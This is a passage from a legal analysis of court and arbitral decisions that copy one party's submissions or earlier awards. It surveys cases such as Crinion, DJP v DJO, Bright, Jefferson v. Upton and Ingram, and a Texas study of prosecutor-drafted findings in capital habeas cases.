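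The Crinions objected to the copying and the impression it gave, but did not ask the appeal court to re-examine the underlying claims. Lord Justice Underhill agreed that Brown had followed a "thoroughly bad practice". Sir Stephen Sedley, whose full reasons appear in the comments on Slaw, compared Brown to an older type of judge who would pick up a pen and have the favoured advocate speak at dictation speed. Sedley wrote that technology had made such copying "seductively easy" to do and "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate. He called it unacceptable even where the copied words express what the judge thought, because a judgment's main purpose is arguably to tell the losers why they lost.

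The court nevertheless dismissed the appeal, partly because of the remaining 6 per cent. Sedley thought that "enough can be teased out" of it to give the Crinions reasons that dealt with their case independently of IG's argument. *Further or Alternatively* compared the result to the story of a magistrate who finds a young defendant not guilty and adds "but don't do it again".

The resulting rule is a little more demanding than the Canadian one. As New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarizes it, a judge may use one side's submissions extensively, with acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case, but must make clear that he or she fully considered the other side's submissions and exercised independent judgment. The English judges expected the text itself to show this, whereas McLachlin said that a judge who fails to use his or her own words departs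 from best practice, but that this does not justify reversal.

Bourne J, another English judge, later applied similar reasoning to a tribunal ruling that the claimant and her counsel estimated was about 90 per cent copied. He suggested that a few words of attribution might have been enough if the copying had been the only problem. Legal Futures' *Tribunal “copied most of ruling” from one side’s submissions* quotes him as saying that the "real problem" was the use of one side's material for so much of the ruling and, above all, "the absence of any reference to the appellant's case".

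### DJP: a template from earlier cases

In arbitration, the parties choose private decision-makers, whose decision, called an award, generally cannot be appealed. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *DJP and others v DJO* (2025) concerned an award whose copied text came from neither side's submissions. Contractors on three projects had sought extra payment from a company managing freight corridors in India after the government raised minimum wages in 2017. A separate panel heard the claims on each project. Dipak Misra, a former Chief Justice of India, presided over all three panels, but the two arbitrators who sat with him in the third case had taken no part in the first two.

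The third award came about three months after the others and had 451 paragraphs. At least 212 of them, or 47 per cent, came from the two earlier awards. The contractors, who had won, emphasized that the panel had written 169 paragraphs from scratch, which leaves 70 in neither count.

The panel had not adapted the old text carefully. It quoted a price-adjustment formula from the wrong contract, applied Indian law to interest and costs although the arbitration was under Singapore law, and discussed a calculation that the freight company had submitted only in an earlier case. About 60 of the legal authorities it cited came from neither party. The company had also newly argued that the contractors failed to keep the required records of their extra costs. The panel omitted this argument from its summary of the company's case, then rejected the older version of that case largely in the earlier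 wording.

The contractors replied that these errors made no difference to the result, and that the template was only a "short cut" for expressing a decision the panel had properly reached. Chief Justice Menon, writing for the court, assessed the errors together because the company had offered them as evidence that the whole process was unfair. He asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would reasonably suspect that the panel had not kept an open mind. This test is easier to meet than the Canadian one, under which the observer must conclude that the judge failed to decide.

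Menon thought such an observer would suspect anchoring and confirmation bias. He used "anchoring" to mean an unconscious tendency to rely on an earlier conclusion without regard to new information and fresh analysis. Confirmation bias is the difficulty of changing a view once formed. He accepted that confirmation bias is a risk whenever one person hears two similar disputes, and that this risk alone is no ground for setting an award aside. Using the earlier awards as the starting point for the new one strengthened the appearance of bias, and so did the errors.

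He also faulted the award because the parties had no chance to comment on the material from the other cases and Misra's colleagues had no direct access to it. The court upheld the cancellation of the whole award but said it was not suggesting bad faith. It had no evidence on whether the other two arbitrators knew where the text came from. If they did not know, Menon wrote, it was hard to see how they could have read the draft diligently against the contract and the evidence and still missed some of the errors. All three arbitrators were retired senior judges, so neither their experience nor the requirement for more than one signature guaranteed a careful check.

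Lim, D'Costa and Campbell point out in *Arbitration* that the copying was discovered because the freight company was a party to all three cases. Awards are confidential, so a company involved only in the third case would have had nothing to compare its award with.

### Copying from one's own earlier decisions

Reusing one's own work can be legitimate. The Singapore Court of Appeal contrasted Misra's award with CNQ v CNR (2023), in which one arbitrator decided two related disputes between the same parties the same way. He gave the parties ample opportunity to address the first award, and he set out the similarities and differences in the second award. The court in CNQ rejected the claim that he had prejudged the second dispute.

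A criminal case, Yap Ah Lai v Public Prosecutor (2014), had the opposite outcome. A district judge gave two offenders identical sentences and explained them in identical terms, despite material differences between their cases. The appeal court thought he had picked out what the cases had in common and treated them as raising the same issues. It considered Yap's sentence afresh and reduced it.

Closing submissions are about the case in hand, so the main danger in copying them is partiality. The losing party has usually seen the submissions and had a chance to answer them, and can compare them with the judgment. An old decision may be neutral, but it concerns a different case, so a decider who reuses it may overlook what is new in the current one. The parties may be unable to point out the omission because they have never seen the old decision.

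Starting from a machine's draft is similar in these respects. The official receives finished prose that already contains a conclusion, that no party has had a chance to correct, and that may include material from outside the record. If an old award can anchor its own author, a fluent new draft could plausibly anchor someone who has not yet formed a view. But Menon relied on earlier judgments for his account of the two biases, and he was deciding what an observer would suspect, so his decision is not evidence of how strong the effect is. The comparison is also imperfect because Misra had heard the earlier cases, while there may be no hearing behind a machine's draft.

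### Which facts made the difference

| Case | Copied text | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cojocaru | 321 of 368 paragraphs, from the winner | Judge rejected some of the winner's key arguments | Presumption held; four of five defendants cleared on the merits |
| Crinion | About 94%, from the winner | Some separate reasoning on the losers' case | Appeal dismissed |
| DJP | At least 212 of 451 paragraphs, from earlier awards | Wrong contract terms and law; new argument omitted | Whole award set aside |
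| CNQ | Same outcome as the arbitrator's earlier award | Parties had addressed it; differences explained | Challenge failed |
| Yap Ah Lai | Crucial passages, from the judge's own judgment | Material differences ignored | Sentence reduced |

The only decision that a court set aside completely had the smallest measured share of copying. Three percentages cannot establish a pattern, particularly when the courts applied different tests and arbitration has no ordinary appeal. But they show that a high percentage was not decisive. The judges paid more attention to whether the signer had departed from the source where the case required it. Groves had done so at least sometimes, while Misra's panel had kept passages that were plainly wrong for the dispute in front of it.

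In Lim Chee Huat v Public Prosecutor (2019), a Singapore district judge copied one party's submissions so closely that he included a typographical error. The appeal court held that a reasonable observer could conclude he had exercised no independent judgment, and it gave his decision no deference. It then examined the evidence itself and reached the same result. A copied typo is trivial, but it suggests that nobody read the sentence carefully. An error-free copy is weaker evidence that someone did, since the source may have been well proofread.

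### Does the presumption protect careless judges?

James Morton, a Toronto lawyer, predicted in Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?* that Cojocaru would lead to "much more of the direct cutting and pasting". *Justice Shortchanged?* (Chong, 2022) treats copied judgments as an ethical problem even when the judge acknowledges the source, because litigants expect a judge to have deliberated critically from a neutral position. Careful and careless copying can produce identical texts, so the losing party must prove that the judge was careless, usually without knowing what happened in chambers. The lack of evidence therefore benefits careless judges.

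McLachlin replied that "Judges are busy" and routinely borrow phrases and paragraphs from earlier cases, textbooks and the parties' arguments. Courts encourage lawyers to file electronically partly because this makes text easier to reuse. If borrowing were enough to cast doubt on a judge's integrity, almost any losing party could find a paragraph to appeal over. York University adds that requiring judges to write everything from scratch would delay cases and raise costs for litigants. But it also quotes the University of Calgary's law blog, which argues that if judges paste in what lawyers write, clients pay for work that the public should fund.

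The reply is convincing against a rule that any copying invalidates a judgment, but less so as a defence of a high threshold when 87 per cent of the text comes from one side. An appeal court could presume that judges acted with integrity in ordinary cases and still require a judge who copies on that scale to show, in the judgment, some engagement with the losing side's best points. The English rule is close to this, and few judges would have faced appeals under it merely for borrowing a paragraph.

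The harm the presumption does also depends on what other review is available. In Cojocaru, four defendants could not show that the judge had failed to decide independently, but they still escaped liability because the Supreme Court checked his findings against the evidence. The Crinions had not challenged the findings, so they had no other ground of appeal when their complaint about copying failed. Parties to an arbitration generally cannot appeal, which is why the Singapore Court of Appeal said courts must pay particular attention to how arbitrators reach their decisions.

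## Deciding before the draft is written and hearing the losing side

American appeal courts look at the order of events to find out whether a judge really decided a case. If the judge settled the result and the reasons before a lawyer began drafting, the lawyer only had to write them down. If the draft came first, the lawyer may have supplied the reasons too.

Courts have worked out an acceptable procedure case by case:

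1. The judge hears both sides while the result is still open, so that the eventual loser has a real chance of winning.
2. The judge announces the decision and its grounds, before the winner's lawyer can influence how the judge explains them.
3. The judge asks for a draft, and the other side knows about the request. Otherwise it is an ex parte contact, a communication between the judge and one side without the other side's knowledge.
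4. The drafter sends the text to the other side, whose lawyer knows the evidence and has every reason to look for mistakes.
5. The judge considers the objections, which point to the passages most likely to be wrong.
6. The judge revises the draft to correct errors and remove advocacy.
7. The judge signs, and becomes answerable for the text.

Appeal courts don't always require every step. According to the Tennessee Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. UHS of Lakeside, Inc.* (2014), most courts since *Bessemer* have allowed judges to use a party's draft if it accurately reflects what the judge decided and the record doesn't create doubt that the judge made the decision. Following the steps makes that doubt unlikely.

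### Bright: a dismissal before the response was due

Charles Koschalk was on probation for corrupting the morals of a girl when he murdered her sister, Annette Bright. The girls' father, John Bright, sued Westmoreland County in Pennsylvania, its probation officers, the city of Monessen and several others, including Koschalk. The county, the city and their officials moved to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that the claims failed even if everything Bright alleged was true.

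According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), the trial judge, Arthur Schwab, indicated at a preliminary conference that he planned to dismiss the case based on an unpublished district court decision. Bright's response was not yet due. The docket fits this account. The defendants filed their motions on 12 and 16 September 2003, the conference was set for 17 September, and Bright responded on 26 September. Schwab also asked the defendants for a "consolidated statement of position" in place of a reply brief. They sent him a proposed opinion and order, which he adopted almost word for word.

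The file showed very little of this. Bright's lawyer raised it in a single footnote and spent the rest of the appeal brief on the merits. The Third Circuit had to ask the defence lawyers for a copy of their draft. It noted that the docket did not show that anyone had filed the draft, and that the copy had no certificate of service, the usual statement that a lawyer has sent a document to the other side.

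Apart from grammar and style, Schwab's only changes were to strike out one sentence and add a section dismissing the claims against Koschalk for lack of jurisdiction. The added section is some evidence of work, because it suggests that somebody in chambers noticed a gap in the draft. It is weaker evidence than the Canadian judge's departures in Cojocaru, because it did not go against anything the drafters wanted.

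Schwab also kept a section that dismissed Bright's state-law claims under a Pennsylvania statute on claims against local governments. The defendants had not relied on that statute in their motions, so Bright had no reason to address it in his response. He said he had no chance to object to the draft either, and the defendants did not contradict him.

The Third Circuit reversed and told Schwab to review the motions independently. It could have decided for itself whether Bright's claims were legally valid, because appeal courts review dismissals de novo. The case complements Bessemer, in which the Supreme Court settled how much weight copied findings get on appeal. A losing party can have a legitimate complaint even when the appeal court gives the trial judge's ruling no weight, because he was also entitled to a trial judge who considered his case.

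### Findings, opinions and the diaper patent

The Third Circuit said Bessemer did not protect Schwab's order because Bessemer concerned findings of fact, which a judge may adopt from a party, while Schwab had adopted an opinion. The court described an opinion as "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims", and an opinion written by a party does not provide that proof.

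The court took the distinction from the Fourth Circuit's *Chicopee Manufacturing Corporation v. Kendall Company* (1961), a dispute over a patent on diaper fabric. In May 1960 the trial judge ruled for the patent's owner, Chicopee, in an order that gave his reasons in general terms and promised a fuller order later. Chicopee's lawyers then wrote a 32-page opinion at his request, with detailed findings and legal discussion, without notice to Kendall's lawyers. The judge made only trivial changes, all on the first and last pages.

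The findings that Chicopee's lawyers prepared for the judge left out a damaging document. The company had originally claimed a fabric with reversed yarns at regular intervals, but that was too expensive to make, so it sold a version with a more random arrangement. It did not broaden its patent claim to cover that version until the goods had been on the market for more than a year, which made the broadened claim invalid under patent law. The omitted document was a confidential memorandum in which Chicopee's own patent attorney acknowledged the problem, writing that "we were forced to broaden the claims without adding to the specification".

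The Fourth Circuit accepted that lawyers may propose findings, but said there was no authority in the federal courts for letting either side's lawyer prepare the opinion. A judge who allows this fails to perform the judicial function, and allowing it without notice to the other side also denies due process. Either fault would have justified sending the case back, but the patent was so clearly invalid that the court ordered the trial judge to dismiss Chicopee's suit. Its remarks about ghostwritten opinions were therefore unnecessary to the result and had less authority than the Third Circuit's reliance on them suggests.

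Findings and opinions are hard to separate, and the document in *Chicopee* was both. Frank's point in *Forness*, that appeal courts can readily correct only legal errors, would even justify a stricter rule for findings than for opinions. The Third Circuit wanted proof that the judge had engaged with the arguments, but a party who loses after a trial presumably wants the same assurance about the testimony.

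A better reason for treating opinions differently, which neither court gave, is that other judges rely on them. The Third Circuit printed the defence lawyers' draft and Schwab's version as an appendix to its own opinion. At least two later decisions cite page 735 as Third Circuit authority on vague allegations in complaints. But the court's own opinion ends on page 732, which Schwab cited for its closing words when he reconsidered the motions in *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2004). So the passage those decisions cite apparently comes from the appendix. The defence lawyers probably wrote it, and the Third Circuit reversed the decision that included it.

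The Third Circuit did not rely on this distinction alone. It also found nothing in the record to show that Schwab had reviewed the motions himself, and its holding covers the copying together with how he obtained the draft. A judge in that circuit who openly requested an opinion, allowed objections and rewrote part of it would have a stronger defence than Schwab, but the court's language about opinions leaves some doubt that the defence would succeed.

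### Jefferson: a private telephone call to the state's lawyers

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in Jefferson v. Upton (2010). Lawrence Jefferson, a Georgia prisoner under sentence of death, had been convicted in 1986 of killing a co-worker during a robbery. He later brought a habeas proceeding, which challenges the lawfulness of a conviction or sentence after the ordinary appeal. He argued that his trial lawyers should have investigated whether his brain had been damaged when a car ran over his head at age two.

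His lawyers had hired a psychologist, Gary Dudley, who recommended further tests in a written report. One of the lawyers, Stephen Schuster, testified that Dudley had then told him the tests might be a waste of time. Dudley denied in an affidavit that he had advised against them. The judge in the habeas proceeding, Joseph Newton, had to decide which of them to believe.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Lawrence Jefferson v. GDCP Warden* (2019) reconstructs what Newton did. He held a two-day hearing in April 1991 and received briefs from both sides later that year. In the summer of 1992, his law clerk called the assistant attorney general, Paula Smith, and asked her to write an order denying Jefferson's claim. Smith did not recall any instructions about its contents, and the clerk testified that Newton had given him none. Smith wrote that the court believed Schuster. Newton signed the order in September,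 changing only the concluding sentence and filling in the date.

Jefferson's lawyers have since counted 21 errors in the order, beginning with "aggravated batty" for "aggravated battery" on the first page. The order also discusses and rejects an affidavit from a lawyer named Michael Hauptman, but no such affidavit existed, and nobody had contacted Hauptman about the case.

A federal appeal court nevertheless relied on Newton's findings when it reinstated the death sentence in 2009. The Supreme Court set that decision aside the following year without oral argument. Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Directs Lower Court to Reconsider Death Penalty Decision* reports. The majority repeated that judges may often adopt a party's findings verbatim, but said the practice might be a problem if a judge requests the findings ex parte, gives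 the opposing party no opportunity to criticize them or submit its own, or adopts findings with "internal evidence suggesting that the judge may not have read them".

Nobody had yet established how Newton worked, so the Court told the lower courts to find out what had happened and whether his findings still deserved a presumption of correctness. It did not decide whether Newton had denied Jefferson a fair hearing or whether Jefferson's lawyers had done their job properly. The three situations are more useful as a checklist than as a holding, because the decision has limited direct reach. It applied a version of the habeas statute that Congress replaced in 1996, and that version still governed Jefferson's case only because he had filed before the change.

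Newton had died by the time anyone questioned the participants. His clerk did not remember seeing the draft or the parties' final briefs, and said he was "flabbergasted". In 2019, 27 years after Newton signed the order, the Eleventh Circuit held that his findings deserved no deference. It agreed with the district court, which had heard the evidence again, that Jefferson's lawyers had failed him, and it ordered a new sentencing proceeding.

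Jefferson had somewhat more opportunity to object than the Eleventh Circuit's summary implies. Smith had sent the draft to Jefferson's lawyers, for which the appeal judges commended her, and the lawyers had it for about five weeks before Newton signed. They asked Newton to step aside and to disclose any private communications, but told him that submitting a competing draft would be "an exercise in futility". Newton refused to step aside and never invited comments on the text.

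The court was still right to count this against the procedure, because a lawyer who merely receives a copy has no reason to think the judge will read objections to it. As a result, nobody told Newton about the missing affidavit. Jefferson's lawyers knew what they had filed, and would probably have pointed out the mistake in 1992 if they had been asked to comment by a fixed date.

### Smith: stating the grounds before inviting a draft

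In *Chicopee* the judge announced his decision first and then kept the drafting secret. A Tennessee judge did nearly the opposite in a lawsuit over the care of James Smith. Smith spent 49 hours in a psychiatric triage centre in Memphis, where staff were assessing him for involuntary commitment, before a hospital diagnosed viral encephalitis. He never fully recovered and died a few months later. His widow, Mary Smith, sued Lakeside, which ran the centre, and other health care providers.

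Lakeside asked for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without a trial. In March 2010 Judge Kay Robilio ruled on five issues in a few sentences, three in Mary Smith's favour and two in Lakeside's. Robilio said some of the issues were "awfully close" but did not explain any of the rulings. Each side was to write the order, including the rationale, for the issues it had won.

Lakeside's lawyers wrote very detailed orders containing nearly every argument from their briefs, including the alternative ones. Mary Smith's lawyer objected that Judge Robilio had not made any of these findings. Robilio agreed, saying, "But I didn't state the foundation for my ruling." Robilio then asked for detailed objections, held another hearing and signed Lakeside's orders anyway.

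In August 2011, Judge Robilio changed position several times during one hearing on the remaining claims. At the next hearing, the judge ruled for Lakeside on all of them and directed its lawyer to "establish the rationale for the court's ruling in quite specific detail". When Mary Smith objected again, Robilio said that parts of the draft may have been things the judge had thought but not said.

Lakeside argued on appeal that a court speaks through its written orders, so the grounds in them became the judge's when the judge signed them. The Tennessee Supreme Court called this a "reverse-engineered circumvention" of a state rule that requires judges to give the legal grounds for a summary judgment. It held that the judge must state those grounds before asking the winner for a draft. A judge can give them aloud when announcing the decision, in a later memorandum, or in a letter that goes to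 every party and into the record. The court upheld the cancellation of the orders without deciding whether Lakeside should have won.

Mary Smith had more opportunity to object than the losing parties in Bright, *Chicopee* or Jefferson. She saw the drafts, filed written objections and argued them in court. But the judge had not given any reasons, so Smith could not show that Lakeside had misstated them. Objections are most useful when both sides know what reasons the draft is supposed to contain.

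### Perlow: two hours to sign 25 pages

The judge in a Florida divorce skipped both protections. Esig Perlow, a disbarred California lawyer, represented himself at a fifteen-day trial over money and the custody of his eight-year-old son. The day before closing arguments, he asked whether he should prepare a proposed judgment. The judge said he had not expected one, since court staff would help write the judgment if Perlow won, but that Perlow was welcome to present one if he had it. The next day, just before closing arguments, the wife's lawyer submitted a draft. Perlow asked to submit his own later that day, and the judge told him there was no need.

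The judge signed the wife's draft within two hours without changing a word. The draft had 25 pages of text and six of financial exhibits, and it prohibited any contact between Perlow and his son until the boy was fourteen. The judge had announced no findings. A lower appeal court affirmed because there was evidence to support the judgment.

In *Perlow v. Berg-Perlow* (2004), the Florida Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that a divorce judge may ask one or both sides for a proposed judgment, but must give the opposing side a chance to review it and object. The court added that the judge should, "when possible", state findings and conclusions on the record before asking, and called this the better practice. This is less strict than the Tennessee rule.

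The speed of a signature is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge had decided beforehand. Two hours is long enough to read 31 pages, and a judge who had already stated his findings could reasonably sign in that time, because he would only need to check that the draft matched them. This judge had stated none, so he had to settle the facts of a fifteen-day trial in the same two hours, unless he had already done so without telling anyone. Justice Lewis found it difficult to understand how the judge could have absorbed the document, let alone considered whether it expressed his own judgment.

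The tone was further evidence. Justice Pariente quoted a passage describing the wife as "one of the most exemplary persons that the Court has seen", which the wife's lawyer had written before closing arguments. So the trial judge's supposed impression of her, which an appeal court would normally respect, came from her own lawyer.

Florida appeal courts have since accepted one safeguard in place of another. In the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Ball v. Ball* (2009), a husband complained that he could not submit his own draft, but the court affirmed because the judge had announced findings and conclusions in the husband's presence. In *Cabrera v. Cabrera* (2008), the judge announced none and adopted the wife's draft except for the amounts of alimony, which he entered himself. The court affirmed that judgment too, and the Florida District Court of Appeal followed it in *Hunter v. Robertson*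 (2022), noting that the adoption in *Cabrera* had not been verbatim. Leaving a blank for the judge to fill in is a modest safeguard, but it gives the judge a decision to make, and alimony is often what the parties care about most.

### Is the early statement only a formality?

A judge could satisfy the Tennessee rule by saying, "I grant the motion for the reasons in the defendant's brief." That takes a few seconds and requires no thought. The Tennessee Supreme Court did not specify how detailed the grounds must be, and the commission that wrote the state's rule noted that they can be less elaborate than findings after a trial. Courts have at least rejected rulings that state no grounds. Day on Torts' *Judge Must Give Basis for Summary Judgment Decision* describes a judge who granted the defendant's motion and left its lawyer to write the findings about duty and foreseeability. A Tennessee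 appeals court vacated the order.

But even a perfunctory statement is useful, because the judge makes it before the draft exists. The losing lawyer can compare the two and object to anything new, and an appeal court can make the same comparison years later. One Florida appeal court, whose approach the state supreme court endorsed in Perlow, treats an inconsistency between the signed judgment and the judge's earlier pronouncement as a reason to reverse, a test it can apply only if the judge made such a pronouncement.

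If Newton had said that he believed Schuster's account of the conversation with Dudley, nobody would have needed to ask his clerk decades later whether he had resolved that conflict. In Bright, even a cursory reference to the defendants' motions would have exposed the problem, because they did not include the argument about the Pennsylvania statute.

The comparison is better at exposing a careless judge than at identifying a careful one. If the judge repeats the winner's brief and the winner's lawyer then expands it into a draft, the judge's statement and the draft will agree because the same lawyer wrote the material for both. As in Crinion, a reader would then have to look for the judge's own answer to the losing side.

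A judge can also give reasons too early. Schwab gave a reason at the conference before he had received Bright's response. Even when the timing is right, a judge who has publicly announced a result has some incentive to defend it against objections, as Bessemer City's lawyer suspected of Judge McMillan. A judge can reduce this risk by requesting drafts from both sides before deciding, as Freudenthal does in Wyoming. The drafts are then openly arguments, and a Florida appeal court has recommended using them as a checklist. But the Tennessee Supreme Court warned that a judge who copies may appear to have merely chosen between two prepared options, so a judge with drafts from both sides still needs independent reasons.

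On balance, the requirement is worthwhile. It takes a conscientious judge a few minutes, and a judge who cannot state any grounds at that point is probably not ready to ask for a draft. The losing side still needs a chance to respond, though. In *Chicopee*, the judge announced a decision, but the draft that followed was secret and left out the most important document. In Smith, the drafts were open but were based only on the winner's briefs.

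Bessemer and Bright differ at almost every step:

| Step | Bessemer | Bright |
|---|---|---|
| Hear both sides | Two-day trial; both candidates and all five committee members testified | Judge signalled dismissal before the plaintiff's response was due |
| Announce the decision and grounds | Short memorandum two days after the trial | At the conference, judge cited an unpublished decision as the basis |
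| Ask for a draft | Winner's lawyer asked to write findings consistent with the memorandum | Defendants asked for a "consolidated statement of position" |
| Give it to the other side | City received the draft and an invitation to respond | No sign that anyone filed or served it |
| Consider objections | City objected in detail; winner's lawyer answered | Plaintiff said he had no chance to object, and nobody disputed it |
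| Revise | Considerable changes to organization and content, including a disputed finding | One sentence removed and one section added; unargued ground kept |
| Sign | Judge issued his own version; Supreme Court upheld the findings | Judge issued a near copy; Third Circuit reversed and sent the case back |

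## Comparing the signed text with the draft and counting adoptions

If a draft survives, a reviewer can compare it with the signed decision and mark every difference. This takes little legal skill and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. That is an advantage in a case like Jefferson, where the judge is dead and his clerk has forgotten the case. The differences are evidence of what the signer did with the draft. Mistakes that appear in both texts are also evidence, because a careful reader would have removed at least some of them.

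When drafts survive from many cases, a reviewer can also count how often judges changed anything. Three researchers did this for death-penalty cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Their count is good evidence of a court's habits, but much weaker evidence about any one decision.

### Changes and leftover mistakes

Reviewers usually separate changes of substance, which affect what the court found or why, from changes of style, such as spelling, layout and titles. This makes sense because an assistant can tidy a text without knowing anything about the case. In Bright, only two changes remained after the appeal court disregarded the stylistic ones.

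A legally trivial change can be better evidence of reading than an important one. Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, record an example of each. In 2007 Judge Mary Lou Keel signed 113 findings and conclusions that Harris County prosecutors had drafted against a prisoner named Escobedo. In two of them, the date and place of an inventory of prison cells are crossed out in pen. The deletion hardly mattered to the result, but whoever made it had read as far as finding 75 and noticed a mistake.

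In the other example, Steven Butler argued that he was intellectually disabled and that the state therefore could not execute him. The judge rejected this in findings that relied heavily on a psychologist, George Denkowski. The state licensing board later disciplined Denkowski, who agreed to stop evaluating death-row prisoners for intellectual disability. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, sent Butler's case back for the judge to reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecutors for new findings and signed them unchanged in February 2012. In at least 19 places the prosecutors had deleted the word "credible" from references to Denkowski's affidavit. These edits were substantive because they concerned a witness's credibility, but the prosecutors kept the conclusions that depended on the affidavit. A dissenting appeal judge wrote that neither the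 amendments nor the process behind them "inspire confidence".

Leftover mistakes vary in the same way. Judge Michael McSpadden signed 99 findings and conclusions against Kevin Kincy with several paragraphs misnumbered, including on the last page, just above the signature line. That suggests haste, but a judge might weigh the evidence properly and never look at the paragraph numbers. A mistake is stronger evidence of careless review if the signer could hardly have read the passage without noticing it.

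### Ex parte Ingram: a judge who was not at the trial

Robert Ingram was sentenced to death in Alabama after a 1995 trial before Judge Jerry Fielding. Ingram later challenged the conviction, and in May 2004 the state filed a proposed order rejecting his petition, with a signature page for Fielding. But Fielding had retired while the petition was pending, and Judge William Hollingsworth had taken over. Hollingsworth signed the draft on 8 June without a hearing. The only changes were to the heading, from "Proposed Order" to "Order", and to the signature page.

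The signed order still contained the statement that "this Court presided over Ingram's capital murder trial and personally observed the performance" of his lawyers. Hollingsworth had not been at the trial. "This Court" can loosely mean the institution rather than the judge, but that reading does not fit "personally observed."

An intermediate appeal court affirmed the order anyway because it found no clear error in the findings. The state argued that the false sentence was harmless, since the order rejected Ingram's claims on other grounds, such as inadequate pleading. In *Ex parte Robert Shawn Ingram* (2010), the Alabama Supreme Court replied that the "first requirement" is that the findings be the trial court's own, and that whether they are clearly erroneous matters only once that requirement is met. The court held that the false sentence undermined any confidence in Hollingsworth's independent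 judgment, and it sent the petition back for him to consider.

A careful judge can miss most factual errors in a draft, because checking them means searching a long record. But Hollingsworth did not need the record to know that he had not presided at the trial. A separate opinion called the evidence "irrefutable", which is slightly too strong, since he might have skimmed the introduction and studied the rest. Still, the sentence was part of the order's explanation of what the findings were based on, so he should have read it carefully. Hollingsworth also tried to cancel the order six weeks after signing it, but the state's 30-day limit had passed. The court did not rely on this attempt, though one justice saw it as further confirmation.

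Ingram's success depended on a change of judge that the state's draft did not reflect. If Fielding had stayed on the bench, the same sentence would have been true, and the court would probably have upheld the order whether or not he had read it. If the state's lawyers had updated one paragraph for the new judge, they would have removed the evidence without making the judge any more careful. The court also kept the general rule that copied findings receive ordinary deference. But a year later it reversed another order, in which a judge had adopted the state's answer to a petition as the decision. An answer is written to oppose the petition, so copying it whole is harder to defend than signing a text that a lawyer prepared as an order.

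### The Hamm order: 89 pages over a weekend

Doyle Hamm was sentenced to death in Alabama in 1987 for killing a motel clerk. He later argued that his trial lawyer had failed to find evidence of his intellectual impairment and possible brain damage. Cohen (2016), in *The Death Penalty Case Where Prosecutors Wrote the Judge’s ‘Opinion’*, recounts how the claim failed in 1999. The state attorney general's office submitted an 89-page opinion on a Friday, and the judge signed it the following Monday, leaving the title as "Proposed Memorandum Opinion". Hamm's lawyers allege that the judge never read it. According to Cohen, who writes as a critic of the practice, no state attorney has refuted this.

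Neither the timing nor the title shows conclusively whether the judge read the draft. At three minutes a page, he could have read 89 pages in about four and a half hours, which is possible over a weekend. Checking them against the trial transcript and Hamm's school and medical records would have taken much longer, unless he had already done that work. The unaltered title suggests that he turned straight to the signature page, but a judge who had read everything might also leave the title for a clerk to fix. The title didn't conflict with anything he personally knew, so his failure to change it is weaker evidence than the false sentence in *Ingram*. A corrected title isn't reassuring either, since somebody corrected Hollingsworth's.

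The content of the opinion gives more reason for doubt. The state's lawyers had described Hamm's new evidence as "cumulative", meaning it repeated what the court had already heard. By Cohen's account, the defence at sentencing lasted 19 minutes and had two witnesses, and the jury heard nothing about Hamm's diagnosis, school record or history of seizures. A judge who compared the opinion with the transcript should at least have asked which earlier evidence the new evidence repeated.

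At the federal appeal court, Judge Adalberto Jordan asked Alabama's lawyers whether they would object if a judge had signed an 89-page ruling drafted by the defence. But he joined his colleagues in denying relief, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The order in Hamm's case was not unusual in Alabama. Cohen cites a 2003 study that found that prosecutors had written the entire order in 17 of 20 recent capital cases.

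### The Harris County count

Since 1995, Texas law has required both sides in a capital habeas proceeding to file proposed findings. The trial judge must then make written findings and may recommend granting or denying relief. The Court of Criminal Appeals then decides whether to grant it. Steiker and colleagues, who teach law at the University of Texas, collected files from that court, the state archives and the county clerk, and compared the proposed findings with those the judges signed.

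Harris County judges had signed more than 200 sets of findings under the 1995 law. The researchers found enough documents to compare 199 of them. They excluded eight in which the prosecutors had recommended relief or further review, which left 191 contested sets.

| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed findings and conclusions adopted word for word | 20,261 of 21,275 | 95% |
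| Sets adopted whole | 183 of 191 | 96% |
| Sets signed without a new heading | 167 of 191 | 87% |
| Judges who adopted every proposal in every set | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Sets preceded by a confirmed live hearing | 25 of 191 | 13% |

Most judges adopted every proposed finding, and a few replaced most of what the prosecutors had written. Judges adopted 183 sets whole, so virtually all of the 1,014 proposals they did not adopt word for word must come from the other eight sets. That is about 127 per set, while an average draft contained 111. The 95 per cent figure is therefore not the result of judges reading each draft and correcting about one finding in twenty.

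Judges rarely accepted a long draft while rejecting the parts that were wrong. One judge did so in a case called Moore, adopting the prosecutors' findings on 47 claims but recommending relief because the prisoner was intellectually disabled. The Court of Criminal Appeals rejected that recommendation, and the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2017.

Six of the eight exceptions were recommendations of relief. In the other 185 sets, judges recommended denying relief, and they wrote their own findings in only two. Not all six recommendations of relief were the judges' own work, since in Eric Cathey's case the judge held a five-day hearing and then adopted the prisoner's draft.

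The researchers counted a set as adopted whole even if it had cosmetic changes. That is reasonable for most of the 16 copied sets with a new title or a new order of paragraphs, but it hides some evidence that someone read the draft. Keel's record counts as complete adoption despite the pen marks in Escobedo's case. Judge Kristin Guiney rearranged many of the 228 proposals against Rick Rhoades and repeated two of them, for a total of 232, so somebody spent time on the text beyond signing it.

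Someone without the draft would probably take the Rhoades findings for the judge's own work. The 179th District Court of Harris County's *Court’s Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* has the right heading, and in it "the Court finds unpersuasive" an art therapist's affidavit about Rhoades's childhood photographs. A prosecutor wrote those words for the judge. The document also contains a small error, giving the name of the Park Hollow Apartments as "Park Holland" in one finding.

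### Dates, notes and duplicate signatures

Going by the clerk's dates, judges often seem to have worked quickly. Prosecutors filed 105 proposed findings against Bill Gates, a prisoner, on 18 March 2008, and the judge signed them the next day. Another judge signed 169 on the day they arrived, in a case whose record included a four-day hearing.

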